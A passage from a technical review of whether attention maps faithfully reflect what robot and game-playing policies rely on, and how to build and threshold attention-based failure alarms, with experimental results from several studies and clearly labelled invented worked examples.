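M is 0 for a connection to keep and −∞ for one to block. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a blocked token gets no weight, and the remaining weights scale up to sum to 1. If three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0, blocking the highest-scoring one changes their weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The model is otherwise unchanged, so any change in success comes from the missing connection.

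The researchers blocked connections in every layer of π0.5 and OpenVLA and ran 200 episodes on each of four LIBERO suites. LIBERO-10 consists of longer tasks, mostly with two parts.

| Blocked connection | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, four-suite average | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, four-suite average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 70.5% |
| Action tokens to image | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 23.4% |
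| Action tokens to text | 39.0% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

π0.5 can hardly do anything when its action tokens cannot draw on the image. That supports displaying its action-token attention, because the map at least shows a connection that the policy needs. For OpenVLA, the same map leaves out more. With the connection from action tokens to the image blocked, it still completed 44% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes. Its text tokens come after the image tokens and can gather information from them, so the action tokens can get visual information through the text. A heatmap of their direct attention to the image doesn't show this route.

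The text route also includes formatting tokens. LIBERO-10 success was 86.0% when the researchers blocked only the instruction words from π0.5's action tokens, but 57.5% when they blocked only the start marker and the line break after the instruction. The model seems to store useful information in these formatting tokens, even though they mean nothing to a person.

Knockout results need careful interpretation. When the researchers stopped π0.5's image and text tokens from exchanging information before the model computed its actions, LIBERO-10 success fell to 0%. Success rose to 71.5% when they also blocked the action tokens from the text, even though this removed more information. A plausible explanation is that text tokens processed without the image ended up in a state that never occurred in training, and this disrupted the actions. If so, some of the collapses in knockout experiments come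 from such unfamiliar states, and not only from the loss of information the model needs.

With both blocks in place, the instruction could not affect the robot's actions, yet the robot still completed 71.5% of the long tasks. It could apparently infer the task from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks share the same scene, its success rate with both blocks was only 10.5%.

Knockout can also help designers choose which layer to display. Blocking the image near π0.5's most vulnerable layer reduced LIBERO-10 success to 4%, while OpenVLA was vulnerable across a wider range of layers. *Look Before Acting* similarly deleted the image tokens covering the robot arm, the object and the area between them in OpenVLA and two other models. Deleting all of these tokens in the deepest layers barely changed the predicted actions, probably because the visual information had already moved into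 other tokens. A map from such a layer could look sensible but have almost no connection to the robot's movement, so a designer should choose a layer where blocking the image changes the actions.

These experiments mostly block whole inputs or large regions. They can show that the image matters at a given layer, but not that the brightest patches matter more than the dark ones.

### Well-placed attention and success

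*VLA-Trace* also measured where the action tokens' attention fell during LIBERO-10 episodes. The image patch with the most attention was on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time in OpenVLA, but only 63% of the time in π0.5. Yet π0.5 succeeded in 93.5% of LIBERO-10 episodes and OpenVLA in 58.0%, so a supervisor who chose between them by this measure would have picked the less successful policy.

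This comparison is limited because it covers only two models, which differ in many other ways, and because it counts a bright spot on the gripper as a hit even if the robot is reaching for the wrong object. When the researchers compared the brightest tenth of patches with the objects alone, the overlap divided by the combined area was about the same for both models (0.15 for OpenVLA and 0.14 for π0.5). The comparison shows that a good-looking map is not enough to identify the better policy, though this does not mean that concentrated attention is harmful.

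A policy can also attend to sensible places while ignoring its instructions. The researchers replaced object names in the LIBERO-10 instructions and compared success rates. When "ketchup" replaced "tomato sauce", success went from 55% to 60%. When "milk" replaced "butter", it went from 100% to 90%. They interpret small changes like these as a sign that the policy kept doing the original task. Other edits had a large effect. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan", for example, reduced success from 75% to 30%. The instruction therefore has some influence, but the policy often does the task it associates with the scene instead.

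An attention map might expose this mistake. If the instruction says ketchup and attention stays on the tomato sauce, a supervisor who remembers the instruction could notice the mismatch. *VLA-Trace* measured attention only in episodes with the original instructions, so its results don't show how often a supervisor could catch the mistake this way.

### Measuring dependence from the image

Researchers can also leave the model's insides alone and change its input. *Embodied Interpretability* does this with random masks, each of which blurs many image patches at once. A patch's score is roughly the average change in the action over all the masks that hid it:

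score(i) = average of ‖a − aₖ‖² over the masks k that hide patch i

Here a is the action for the original image and aₖ is the action under mask k. Each mask hides other patches too, but their effects tend to average out over many masks.

The researchers compared this score with ordinary attention weights in π0.5. In 1,000 episodes, they altered parts of the image that were irrelevant to the task by changing textures or shapes or by adding patches. If a map is faithful, it should change more when the action changes more. The correlation between the two changes was 0.64 to 0.78 for the masking score, depending on the type of alteration, and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights. The test may favour the masking score, which is itself calculated from changes in the action. Even so, attention weights did change with the action, so they are still useful as a rough guide.

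An image map leaves out how much the image matters compared with the robot's other inputs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, measured this by running the policy three times at each step: normally, with the image replaced by zeros, and with the robot's readings of its own body replaced by zeros. From the resulting changes in the action they calculated

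image share = E_image / (E_image + E_body)

where E_image and E_body are the sizes of the two changes. For a model called X-VLA, the image share was about 30% in LIBERO and about 93% in a simulation of a different robot. In π0.5 it varied during a task, with changes around the moments when the gripper closed and opened.

An attention map calculated over image patches alone looks the same whether the image share is 30% or 93%. Displaying the image share next to the map would let the supervisor see when to give the map less weight. The three runs don't rule out live use, since Zhang, Wu and colleagues used the method's measurements to correct the actions of a physical two-armed robot. But the result for X-VLA means that findings from a faithfulness test in one environment may not hold in another.

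### Faithful or only presentable?

Training a model's attention towards human gaze makes the map easier for people to read. It makes the map more faithful only if it also changes what the policy uses. The best test is to give the policy a misleading cue that it could easily learn to rely on, then check whether gaze training reduces that reliance.

Relying on such a cue is called causal confusion. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking perfectly, a network trained on the driver's recordings could learn to rely on it and ignore the traffic lights. When the network drives by itself, the dashboard light stays off until the network brakes, so the network may never brake. Gaze might help because human drivers rarely look at the dashboard light.

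In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 Atari games. They recorded where people looked while playing, then trained networks with a penalty for internal activity that did not match the gaze. In one version, they added an indicator of the player's previous action to the images. Players often repeat an action, so a network can do well in training by copying the indicator.

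With the misleading indicator, GABRIL scored on average 27% more than plain behaviour cloning. A gaze head like the one in the drone study, labelled GRIL in the comparison, scored 13% more. Without the indicator, the gains were 13% and 5%. Gaze training therefore helped more when the misleading indicator was present, which suggests that it changed the policy and not only the map.

However, the indicator still misled the gaze-trained networks. The published scores imply that, averaged over the 15 games, it lowered behaviour cloning's score by about 30%, the gaze-head method's by 25% and GABRIL's by 22%. In Demon Attack, GABRIL's score fell from 1,123 to 437. In Road Runner and Up'n Down, GABRIL had no real advantage over behaviour cloning once the indicator was present.

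The mathematics behind GABRIL helps explain why the protection is only partial. The network extracts features from the image, then uses them to calculate both its action and a gaze map. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that human gaze does not react to the misleading cue. If the gaze map were enough to recover these features completely, the action would depend on the gaze map alone, and the cue could not affect it. But they acknowledge that this condition doesn't hold in practice, since a policy needs to know more than where a person would look. The features therefore contain information that is missing from the gaze map, which can still include the cue.

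A network could in principle keep using the indicator while the map stays dark there, because the map shows the strength of activity averaged over all the channels (the separate feature maps in a layer). A weak signal in one channel will barely show in that average, but the next layer can still give it a large weight.

The Atari experiment would suit a test for this because the researchers know where the misleading cue is. They could change only the indicator in a frame and record both the action and the map. If the action changed but the map stayed dark around the indicator, gaze training would have hidden the policy's dependence on the indicator from the supervisor. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report game scores for this experiment, but no such test of the map. They support their claim of explainability with example frames from simulated driving, in which the gaze-trained network's map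 highlights a bicycle and oncoming cars. They also note that GABRIL does not address confusion over time, such as when a policy learns to repeat its recent actions. A map of a single image would not reveal that habit either.

On this evidence, gaze training probably makes a policy depend somewhat more on the things people look at. But it also directly trains the map to resemble human gaze, so the resemblance is no longer a good sign that the map is faithful. A gaze-trained map needs a separate test of faithfulness at least as much as raw attention does.

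### A covering test

The simplest test covers the highlighted part of an image and checks whether the action changes more than it does when something else is covered. A designer can run it on recorded frames before anyone relies on the display:

1. Run the policy on a frame and store the action and the map. If the policy starts from random noise, use the same noise in every run.
2. Cover the brightest region, run the policy again and measure how far the action moves from the original.
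3. Restore the frame, cover a dark region of the same size and measure the change again.
4. Repeat this over many frames, including frames from failed runs and unfamiliar scenes.

The dark region should usually contain another object. If it is always bare table, almost any map that highlights objects will pass the test, even if it highlights the wrong object.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A robot is about to pick up a cup, and the map is bright on the cup. A kettle of about the same size stands next to the cup, in a dark part of the map. The policy's output is the gripper's next movement in millimetres.

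| Frame (invented numbers) | Right | Forward | Down | Change from the original movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 0 | 10 | – |
| Cup covered | 8 | 9 | 10 | √(12² + 9² + 0²) = 15 mm |
| Kettle covered | 20 | 3 | 6 | √(0² + 3² + 4²) = 5 mm |

Covering the cup changes the movement three times as much as covering the kettle, as expected if the map is faithful. If the results were reversed, the map would be wrong for this frame. If both changes were about 1 mm, the policy would hardly be using either object at that moment, and the map would explain little about the movement.

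A single frame proves little, so suppose the designer tests 100 frames from separate runs. In 83 of them, covering the bright region changes the action more than covering the comparison region does. If the map were unrelated to the action, the expected count would be about 50. With 83, the map is informative but still misleading in about one frame in six, and the designer should check whether the misleading frames cluster in a particular task or stage.

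The choice of covering can change the result a great deal. *VLA-Trace* covered parts of the image throughout whole episodes and measured π0.5's success, which averaged 86.6% with nothing covered:

| Covered region | Filled with background colour | Filled with black | Blurred into a mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 10.2% | 40.8% | 57.5% |
| Gripper | 33.7% | 79.9% | 74.2% |

Covering the gripper in black suggests that π0.5 hardly needs to see it, but covering it in the background colour suggests that seeing it is essential. This is probably because a black shape still shows where the gripper is, whereas the background colour hides it. A small change after covering an object may therefore mean that its position was still visible.

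Covering can also exaggerate a region's importance. When the researchers painted everything except the robot and the task objects black, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, fell from 99.8% to 47.4% on LIBERO-Object. With a mosaic over the same area, it was still 95.0%. The policy may use the layout of the background, which a mosaic partly preserves, or the large black area may have disrupted it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Atrey and colleagues object more generally that the environment would never produce a covered image, so the network's response to one may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

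Covering the dark region in the same way only partly solves this problem, because a black square disturbs the image of a cluttered shelf differently from that of a plain table. A designer should try at least two kinds of covering and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them. Where possible, changing the scene itself, in a simulator or on the real table, is better because the policy still receives a natural image. Moving the cup 10 centimetres to the left should move the end of the reach by about the same distance, provided the cup is still within reach and in view. Moving the kettle should make little difference unless it gets in the way.

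## Defining a departure from expected attention

The covering test shows whether the robot's next movement depends on the bright parts of the map, but not whether the map is normal. If 40% of the attention is on a cup and 30% on the gripper, a supervisor needs to know what those figures usually are at this point in the task. The reference map is the attention map that counts as expected in a given situation, and a departure is a difference from it that exceeds a threshold. A designer has to choose the reference map, the measure of difference and the threshold, and a bad choice of any of them can produce constant false alarms or no alarms.

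### Four possible references

| Reference map | What it can catch | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model of human gaze | Neglect of something a person would look at | Failures in which attention looks human; false alarms when a good policy attends elsewhere |
| The objects in the task | Attention on the wrong object | Poor handling of the right object; obstacles that the instruction doesn't mention |
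| The policy's own successful runs | Unusual attention of any kind, including the right objects in the wrong order | Bad habits that also occur in successful runs; tasks with no successful runs |
| The supervisor's unaided expectation | New hazards that no stored map covers | Faint or brief changes; false alarms when the policy's normal attention looks odd |

If the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate", the obvious expectation is attention on the bowl and the plate. Checking this takes a mask, which is an outline of each object in the image. An object's share of attention is then

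share(o) = Σₚ aₚ × cₚₒ

where aₚ is the attention on patch p and cₚₒ is the fraction of that patch that the object covers. If the bowl fills one patch with 20% of the attention and half of another with 10%, its share is 25%.

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor on these shares. The monitor tracks the combined share of the objects named in the instruction, the share of whichever other object has the most attention, the combined share of all remaining objects, and the share of the gripper. It then compares how these four shares change over time with how they changed in a successful run of the same task, so it uses both the task objects and the policy's own successes as references.

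They tested it in simulation on four VLA models, with ten kitchen tasks and 130 reworded instructions per model. They also tried simpler signals under the same alarm rule, which set its thresholds from successful runs and mistakenly stopped 3–5% of them. The table shows the percentage of failed runs each signal caught.

| Signal | OpenVLA (67 failures) | OpenVLA-OFT (15) | UniVLA (25) | π0.5 (11) |
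|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the named objects | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |
| The same share, matched to the course of a successful run | 66% | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| All four shares, matched to the course of a successful run | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |

Attention on the named objects was a weak signal by itself, probably because the right amount of attention on the plate depends on whether the robot has already picked up the bowl. The full monitor did much better, though the counts for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are small. In most of the failures it did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it, and no reference map can catch such a failure while attention stays normal. Some false alarms came from runs in which attention moved harmlessly from the gripper to the target a second earlier than in the reference run.

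The simulator supplied exact masks. When Darwish and colleagues replaced them with masks from image-recognition software, the monitor caught up to five percentage points fewer failures, partly because the software merged a cabinet and its three drawers into a single object. Attention on the wrong drawer would then look the same as attention on the right one.

Comparing a policy's attention with its attention in its own successful runs allows for the policy's habits. π0.5 normally spreads its attention widely, and this comparison would not treat that as a fault. But it would also accept bad habits, such as that of the Pong network that won while attending almost entirely to its own paddle. Averaging the successful maps patch by patch is also useful only if the objects stay in roughly the same places. If the cup moves between runs, the average spreads the attention on it across the table, so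 each object's share of attention is a better basis for comparison.

The bigger limitation is that the policy has to succeed before there are any runs to use as references. Darwish and colleagues recombined the verbs and objects of one scene into 87 new instructions, of which 24 were feasible, and none of the four models completed any of them. The object shares were still somewhat informative. In the 23 runs in which OpenVLA's robot approached the most relevant named object, that object's median share of attention early in the run was 0.26, compared with 0.06 in the other runs. For a new task, a designer could start with the object shares and switch to successful runs once there are enough of them.

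The 2021 drone proposal used no stored map and relied on the supervisor's own expectation. A person can notice things that nobody planned for, such as a glass about to roll off the table. But people compare maps rather crudely. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, note that people judge mainly by the brightest areas, hardly notice small values, and are strongly influenced by contrast. Changing the display's colour scale could therefore create an apparent departure or hide a real one.

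Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTP*, first inspected attention maps by hand to find image tokens that distract VLA models. This was impractical because a single episode can involve thousands of action tokens, so they switched to an automatic method. They also warn that human intuition about good attention may not suit the model, since different models may work best with different patterns. A supervisor who has never seen a policy's normal maps runs the same risk of misjudging its attention by intuition.

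### Human gaze as a standard

A gaze model learns from people working under particular conditions, which affect where they look. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* measured the effect of the demonstration device. Sixteen people picked up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest. Half used their bare hands and three robot-like devices, and the other half used their bare hands with and without a headset showing a camera view. For each run, the researchers calculated whether gaze was closer on average to the task object or to the hand or gripper.

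With the leader-follower rig, gaze was closer to the object in significantly fewer runs than with bare hands, both when picking up and when placing. The device had a large effect overall (partial η² = 0.70, meaning it accounted for 70% of the variation not explained by the other factors). In the headset group, participants' gaze shifted more towards the hand with a view from above than with a first-person view. People looked mostly at the object when picking it up, but divided their gaze between the object and its destination when placing it. Telling participants to look at the task objects also shifted their gaze. The same person could therefore supply different reference maps for the same scene.

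The researchers then trained a gaze predictor on the recordings from each device and used its predictions to train a policy. All the policies learned from the same robot demonstrations, so only the gaze differed. Each figure in the table comes from 16 trials.

| Source of gaze | Pick up | Place | Pick up, with unfamiliar objects nearby | Place, with unfamiliar objects nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
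| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Bare hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held robot gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Control arm used directly on the objects | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Leader-follower rig | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Differences of one or two trials mean little, but many of the gaps are far larger. Gaze from the hand-held gripper was as good as natural gaze for picking up but much worse than no gaze for placing. These results measure how useful the gaze is for training, not for warnings. But if training on gaze from a device leads a policy to attend to the wrong parts of the image, that gaze is a doubtful standard for judging where another policy attends.

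Gaze also leaves out part of what people take in. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared game-playing networks with human players in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, and noted that people can attend to things in memory without looking at them. Someone carrying a cup past a kettle may glance at the kettle once and then keep track of it from memory or out of the corner of the eye. A policy that receives only the current images has to find the kettle again in every frame, so steady attention to it can be sensible even if a gaze model predicts almost none.

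People watching a task may also look in different places from people doing it. Someone placing a cup has to check where it will land, but a viewer can follow the gripper or look around. Pani and colleagues recorded the gaze of operators on their physical robot, but for the simulated LIBERO tasks they recorded people watching finished demonstrations. Training with the viewers' gaze still raised success on LIBERO-Spatial from 57.9% to 69.6%. The researchers did not compare viewers with operators on the same task. Because a supervisor is also a viewer, viewers' gaze may be closer to what a supervisor expects, even if operators' gaze may better reflect what the task requires.

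The reference would often be synthetic gaze, the output of a network that predicts where people would look. Pani and Yang compared their synthetic gaze with the eye movements of people watching simulation videos. They took the 32 image regions where people looked most and the 32 with the most predicted gaze, then divided the number of regions in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 68.6%, or about 26 shared regions out of 32, so about a fifth of the predicted regions were not among those where people looked most. For the top 64 regions, the overlap was 82.3%, or about 58 shared regions, though larger sets are easier to match because they cover more of the image.

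The choice of predictor also matters. Pani and Yang's main predictor analyses short video clips. When they replaced it with DeepGaze, a model designed for still images, success on LIBERO-Spatial was 86.3%, hardly better than without gaze.

Even the video predictor would need changes before it could supply a live reference. It uses frames from before and after the current moment, which works for recordings but would delay a live display. It also isn't given the robot's instruction, so it must infer the task from the video. If the robot reaches for the wrong bottle, the predicted gaze may follow the gripper there, and the reference would then match the robot's mistake.

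### Measuring the difference

Once there is a reference, the designer needs a number for how far the policy's map differs from it. The KL divergence, which the gaze-trained models used as a training penalty, also works as a measure:

KL = Σⱼ rⱼ × ln(rⱼ / aⱼ)

Here rⱼ is the reference's share on patch j, aⱼ is the policy's share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. The other common choice is the correlation coefficient (CC):

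CC = Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)(aⱼ − ā) / √(Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)² × Σⱼ (aⱼ − ā)²)

where r̄ and ā are the average shares. It is 1 when the two maps rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one is high where the other is low.

Suppose an image has only four patches, which show a cup, a plate, a bare table and a kettle:

| Map | Cup | Plate | Table | Kettle | KL | CC |
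|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy, slightly different | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Policy, mostly on the kettle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.11 | −0.42 |

For the map with most of its attention on the kettle, the cup contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.36 to the KL divergence. The plate contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.07, the table 0, and the kettle 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) = −0.18. The total is 1.11. This high score comes entirely from the cup, which gets less attention than expected. The kettle gets six times its expected attention, but its term lowers the total.

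This happens because the formula multiplies each patch's logarithm by the reference share. When human gaze is the reference, patches that people ignore therefore have almost no weight, as in gaze training.

Guo and colleagues chose this direction, from human to machine, for that reason. They treat a person's look at an object as good evidence that the object matters, but they don't treat the lack of a look as evidence that it doesn't matter. Swapping r and a would mainly penalize attention to places that people ignore, such as a policy's attention to the kettle.

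Correlation penalizes neglect and extra attention equally, so a low value doesn't show which has occurred. The equal penalty suits a reference made from the policy's own successful runs, where unexpected attention to the kettle is as suspicious as neglect of the cup. With a human gaze reference, KL divergence from human to policy is safer, although it can be slow to rise when a distraction leaves some attention on the right object.

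KL is also extremely sensitive to values near zero. Bylinskii and colleagues compared gaze maps for 300 photographs, each with 39 viewers. A single viewer's map correlated with the group's at 0.53 on average, better than the 0.38 for a map that assumes people look at the centre. On KL, the single viewer scored 6.19, far worse than the centre map (1.24) and a uniform map (2.09). The single viewer's map was empty in places where other people had looked, and each of these gaps worsened its KL score heavily. The 0.53 correlation also suggests that one demonstrator or supervisor only roughly represents people in general.

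The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the policy's shares, but the result then depends on the constant. For example, consider a patch that has a reference share of 0.1 and gets no attention from the policy. Its contribution is 3.4 with the constant that Bylinskii and colleagues use, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and 0.46 with a constant of 0.001.

Neither measure takes distance into account. If two bright spots don't overlap, the score is the same whether they are in adjacent patches or at opposite ends of the table, so a slight shift of the camera could look like a serious departure. Blurring both maps or adding up attention by object helps. The earth mover's distance measures how much attention would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other, but it takes much more computation.

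Scores therefore depend on the number of patches, the blur and the added constant. Guo and colleagues' gaze model for Atari games had an average KL of 1.41 and a correlation of 0.56 with players' real gaze, which they describe as high accuracy. Yet the badly misdirected map in the four-patch example had a lower KL, 1.11. No single cut-off suits every display, so the designer has to find one from runs of the policy.

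### Setting a threshold for each phase

Designers usually set the threshold from successful runs alone, because failures can take too many forms to collect in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) tested this approach with scores that don't use attention. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged.

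The method is called conformal prediction. *Foresight* (2026) sets out a version in which the threshold varies over time:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + q × σ(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t, σ(t) measures how much those scores vary, and q sets how far above average a score may go. To find q, the designer calculates (score − μ) / σ throughout each successful run and keeps the run's largest value. If false alarms are acceptable in 5% of successful runs, the designer sets q so that about 95% of these values fall below it.

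The same calculation works with task phases in place of time. In an example with invented numbers, the designer has 99 successful runs of "put the bowl on the plate". For each phase, the designer averages the shares of attention on the bowl, the plate, the gripper and everything else, and uses these averages as the reference. The score is the KL divergence from the reference to the current shares, and the designer records each run's highest score in each phase.

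| Phase (invented numbers) | Average highest score, μ | Spread, σ | Threshold with q = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Grasp | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Carry | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Place | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

To get q, the designer converts each run's four scores with (score − μ) / σ, keeps the largest, and ranks the 99 results from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the value at rank (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, where n is the number of runs. With 99 runs this is the 95th value, which is 2.5 in this example. A 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs, and with exactly 19, q is the largest value, so a single odd run sets the threshold.

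A score of 0.45 would trigger an alarm during the grasp or the placing, but not during the reach or the carry. A constant threshold would have to be around 0.70 to avoid alarms during normal carrying, so it would miss a score of 0.45 during the grasp. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a constant threshold, taken from the highest score in each run, as simple but conservative. The designer should also use one q for all four phases, because allowing 5% false alarms in each phase separately could stop up to 20% of successful runs.

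The display also needs to know which phase the robot is in. The clock is a poor guide because some successful runs are slower than others. When Darwish and colleagues compared runs at fixed times, their monitor caught only 60% of UniVLA's failures, down from 96%. The closing and opening of the gripper could mark the phases, but a robot in trouble may close its gripper on nothing. Their monitor uses dynamic time warping, which finds the cheapest way to match two sequences that run at different speeds:

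D(i, j) = c(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

Here c(i, j) is the difference between the four shares at step i of the current run and those at step j of the reference run, and D(i, j) is the lowest total difference over all ways of matching the two runs up to those steps. The three options are to advance either run while the other stays at its current step, or to advance both. Neither run can go back. A slow grasp therefore adds little to the total, while attention on the wrong object adds to it at every step.

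A robot that is stuck can still show normal attention for the phase it is stuck in. To catch this, the monitor uses a second score to track whether the whole sequence of attention has appeared yet. With only one of the two scores, the monitor's detection rate for its worst model fell from 87% to between 63% and 67%. A time limit on each phase could provide a similar benefit in a display with separate phases.

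The definition also needs to tolerate short glances. Darwish and colleagues' monitor ignores the first two seconds, while attention settles, and raises an alarm only when a score has stayed above its threshold for three seconds. The drone pilot's quick jumps between obstacles would probably not trigger an alarm under this rule, but every alarm comes at least three seconds after the departure begins.

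*SAFE* (2025) explains that with a threshold set this way, at most the chosen percentage of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. The threshold doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch. Strictly, the false-alarm guarantee also requires the averages and spreads to come from different runs than the ones used to set q. Darwish and colleagues used the same runs for both, so they don't claim the guarantee. When they used separate runs, average detection for OpenVLA-OFT fell from 87% to 76%, and the results varied widely because so few runs were left to set q.

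The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that this is only approximately true when a threshold set on familiar tasks is applied to new ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that changes in the environment, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors can also make new runs differ, and recommends recalculating the thresholds during long use. Retraining the policy is another reason to recalculate them.

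## Checking whether departures come before failures

A threshold set on successful runs limits false alarms, but it doesn't show that departures come before failures. To check this, a designer needs records of failed runs that include the attention map at every step and the moment of failure. The lead time is the time between a warning and the failure. A warning that comes after a dropped cup has hit the floor gives no lead time, even if it correctly identifies the run as a failure.

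### Failures of looking and failures of deciding

In their comparison of game-playing networks with human players, Guo and colleagues took 100 frames from just before the network lost a life in each of five Atari games and compared them with 100 frames spread evenly over ordinary play. They left out a sixth game, Freeway, because the network played it almost perfectly. The networks' attention maps came from blurring parts of the frame, and the human maps came from a model that predicts gaze. Recorded gaze would not have worked, because the networks get into positions that expert players avoid. The gaze model therefore had few such positions to learn from, so it may be least accurate in the frames before a failure.

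In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring rooms full of traps, the network's attention was significantly less human-like before a lost life than in ordinary play. In one frame, the network missed an enemy that the gaze model highlighted. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, attention was instead more human-like before a lost life. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the network attended to Pac-Man and the nearby ghost, much as a person would, and then ran into the ghost.

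Guo and colleagues use this difference to separate two kinds of failure. In "bad perception", the network doesn't attend to something important. In "bad policy", it attends to the right things but still chooses the wrong action. Breakout had examples of both. In one frame, the network didn't attend to the ball. In another, it attended to the ball and the paddle could still have reached it, but the network missed.

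A departure alarm can only catch failures in which the network's attention is in the wrong place. If a network playing Ms. Pac-Man attends to a ghost as expected and then steers into it, its attention differs little from the reference map and no alarm sounds. In this game, an alarm based on human gaze would probably sound less often before a lost life than during ordinary play.

The increase in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest may be due more to the scene than to the network. When a ghost is right next to Pac-Man, there is one obvious thing to look at, so almost any two maps will agree. It would be fairer to compare the moments before a death with dangerous moments that the network survived. For a robot, that means comparing failed grasps with successful grasps, not with whole successful runs.

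Guo and colleagues also examined the networks' attention on late-game frames from expert players, beyond the networks' own best scores. Attention became less human-like in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, possibly because new objects had appeared. In one frame, the network attended to a familiar ladder and missed a new enemy. Attention became more human-like in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where the late game has the same objects but more of them, moving faster. A departure alarm may therefore work best when the trouble comes from an unfamiliar object, though five games are limited evidence.

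Attention was a better guide to how well a network played overall. During training, the average correlation between the networks' maps and the human maps rose from 0.17 to 0.32, and this similarity correlated strongly with the game score (0.81). But that relationship isn't enough to predict when a particular network is about to lose a life.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this work on training. They add up saliency by object and track each object's share as the network learns, using the same test inputs throughout so that any change must come from the network. They also run behavioural tests, such as changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout, because attention alone can't establish that a policy uses what it attends to. These methods could help a developer find a bad habit before anyone relies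 on the policy, but warning a supervisor during a run is a different task.

Guo and colleagues suggested that states in which a network's attention differs drastically from an expert's may need human intervention, which is close to the drone researchers' proposal. But they did not test an alarm based on this difference, and their frames come from right before a life was lost, so the results don't show how much earlier the difference began.

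### Irrelevant attention in robot policies

The token-pruning study DTP has evidence from robot policies. Li and colleagues ran three VLA models, SpatialVLA, Nora and UniVLA, on simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. They classed the image tokens most closely connected to the words of the instruction as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, then added up the attention that the action tokens gave to the irrelevant ones.

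In all three models, failed episodes had more irrelevant attention than successful ones (p < 0.001, meaning a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two groups were alike). The gap was clearest in the middle of the episode, when the robot starts to grasp and move the object.

No person labelled the images, so "irrelevant" here is the model's own classification. For SpatialVLA and Nora, the relevant part of the image is where attention from the instruction tokens is highest. If a model confuses the carrot with an orange block, the block may count as relevant, and attention to it will look normal.

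Li and colleagues also tested whether changing the attention changed success. At each step, their method multiplies the highest attention on any relevant token by a tolerance factor, then removes every irrelevant token whose attention exceeds the product. The table shows average success on four tasks with a simulated WidowX robot arm.

| Model | Unchanged | Distracting tokens removed | Random irrelevant tokens removed |
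|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 29.2% | 37.5% | 17.7% |
| Nora | 6.2% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| UniVLA | 68.7% | 74.0% | 62.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 24 attempts per task, or 96 per model, so the gains amount to eight, five and five extra successes. Each gain could be luck, but all three are in the same direction. On a simulated Google robot, SpatialVLA and Nora gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points, and Nora's success on LIBERO-10 rose from 69.6% to 76.2%.

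This is better evidence than the difference between failed and successful episodes, because it suggests that distraction causes some failures rather than merely accompanying them. SpatialVLA still failed in 60 of 96 attempts with pruning, so either distraction isn't the main cause or pruning removes only part of it. Removing irrelevant tokens at random also made all three models worse. The policies must therefore use something in the supposedly irrelevant parts of the image, and an alarm that treated all attention there as a sign of trouble would be wrong.

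#### From a group difference to an alarm

A difference in attention between successful and failed episodes can have a low p-value and still be too small for a useful alarm. For example, with invented numbers, irrelevant attention might average 0.40 in successful episodes and 0.45 in failed ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. With 200 episodes of each kind, this difference would normally give a p-value far below 0.001. But if the values follow a bell curve and the threshold is set so that 5% of successful episodes trigger an alarm, the threshold is about 0.56, and only 13% of failed episodes exceed it.

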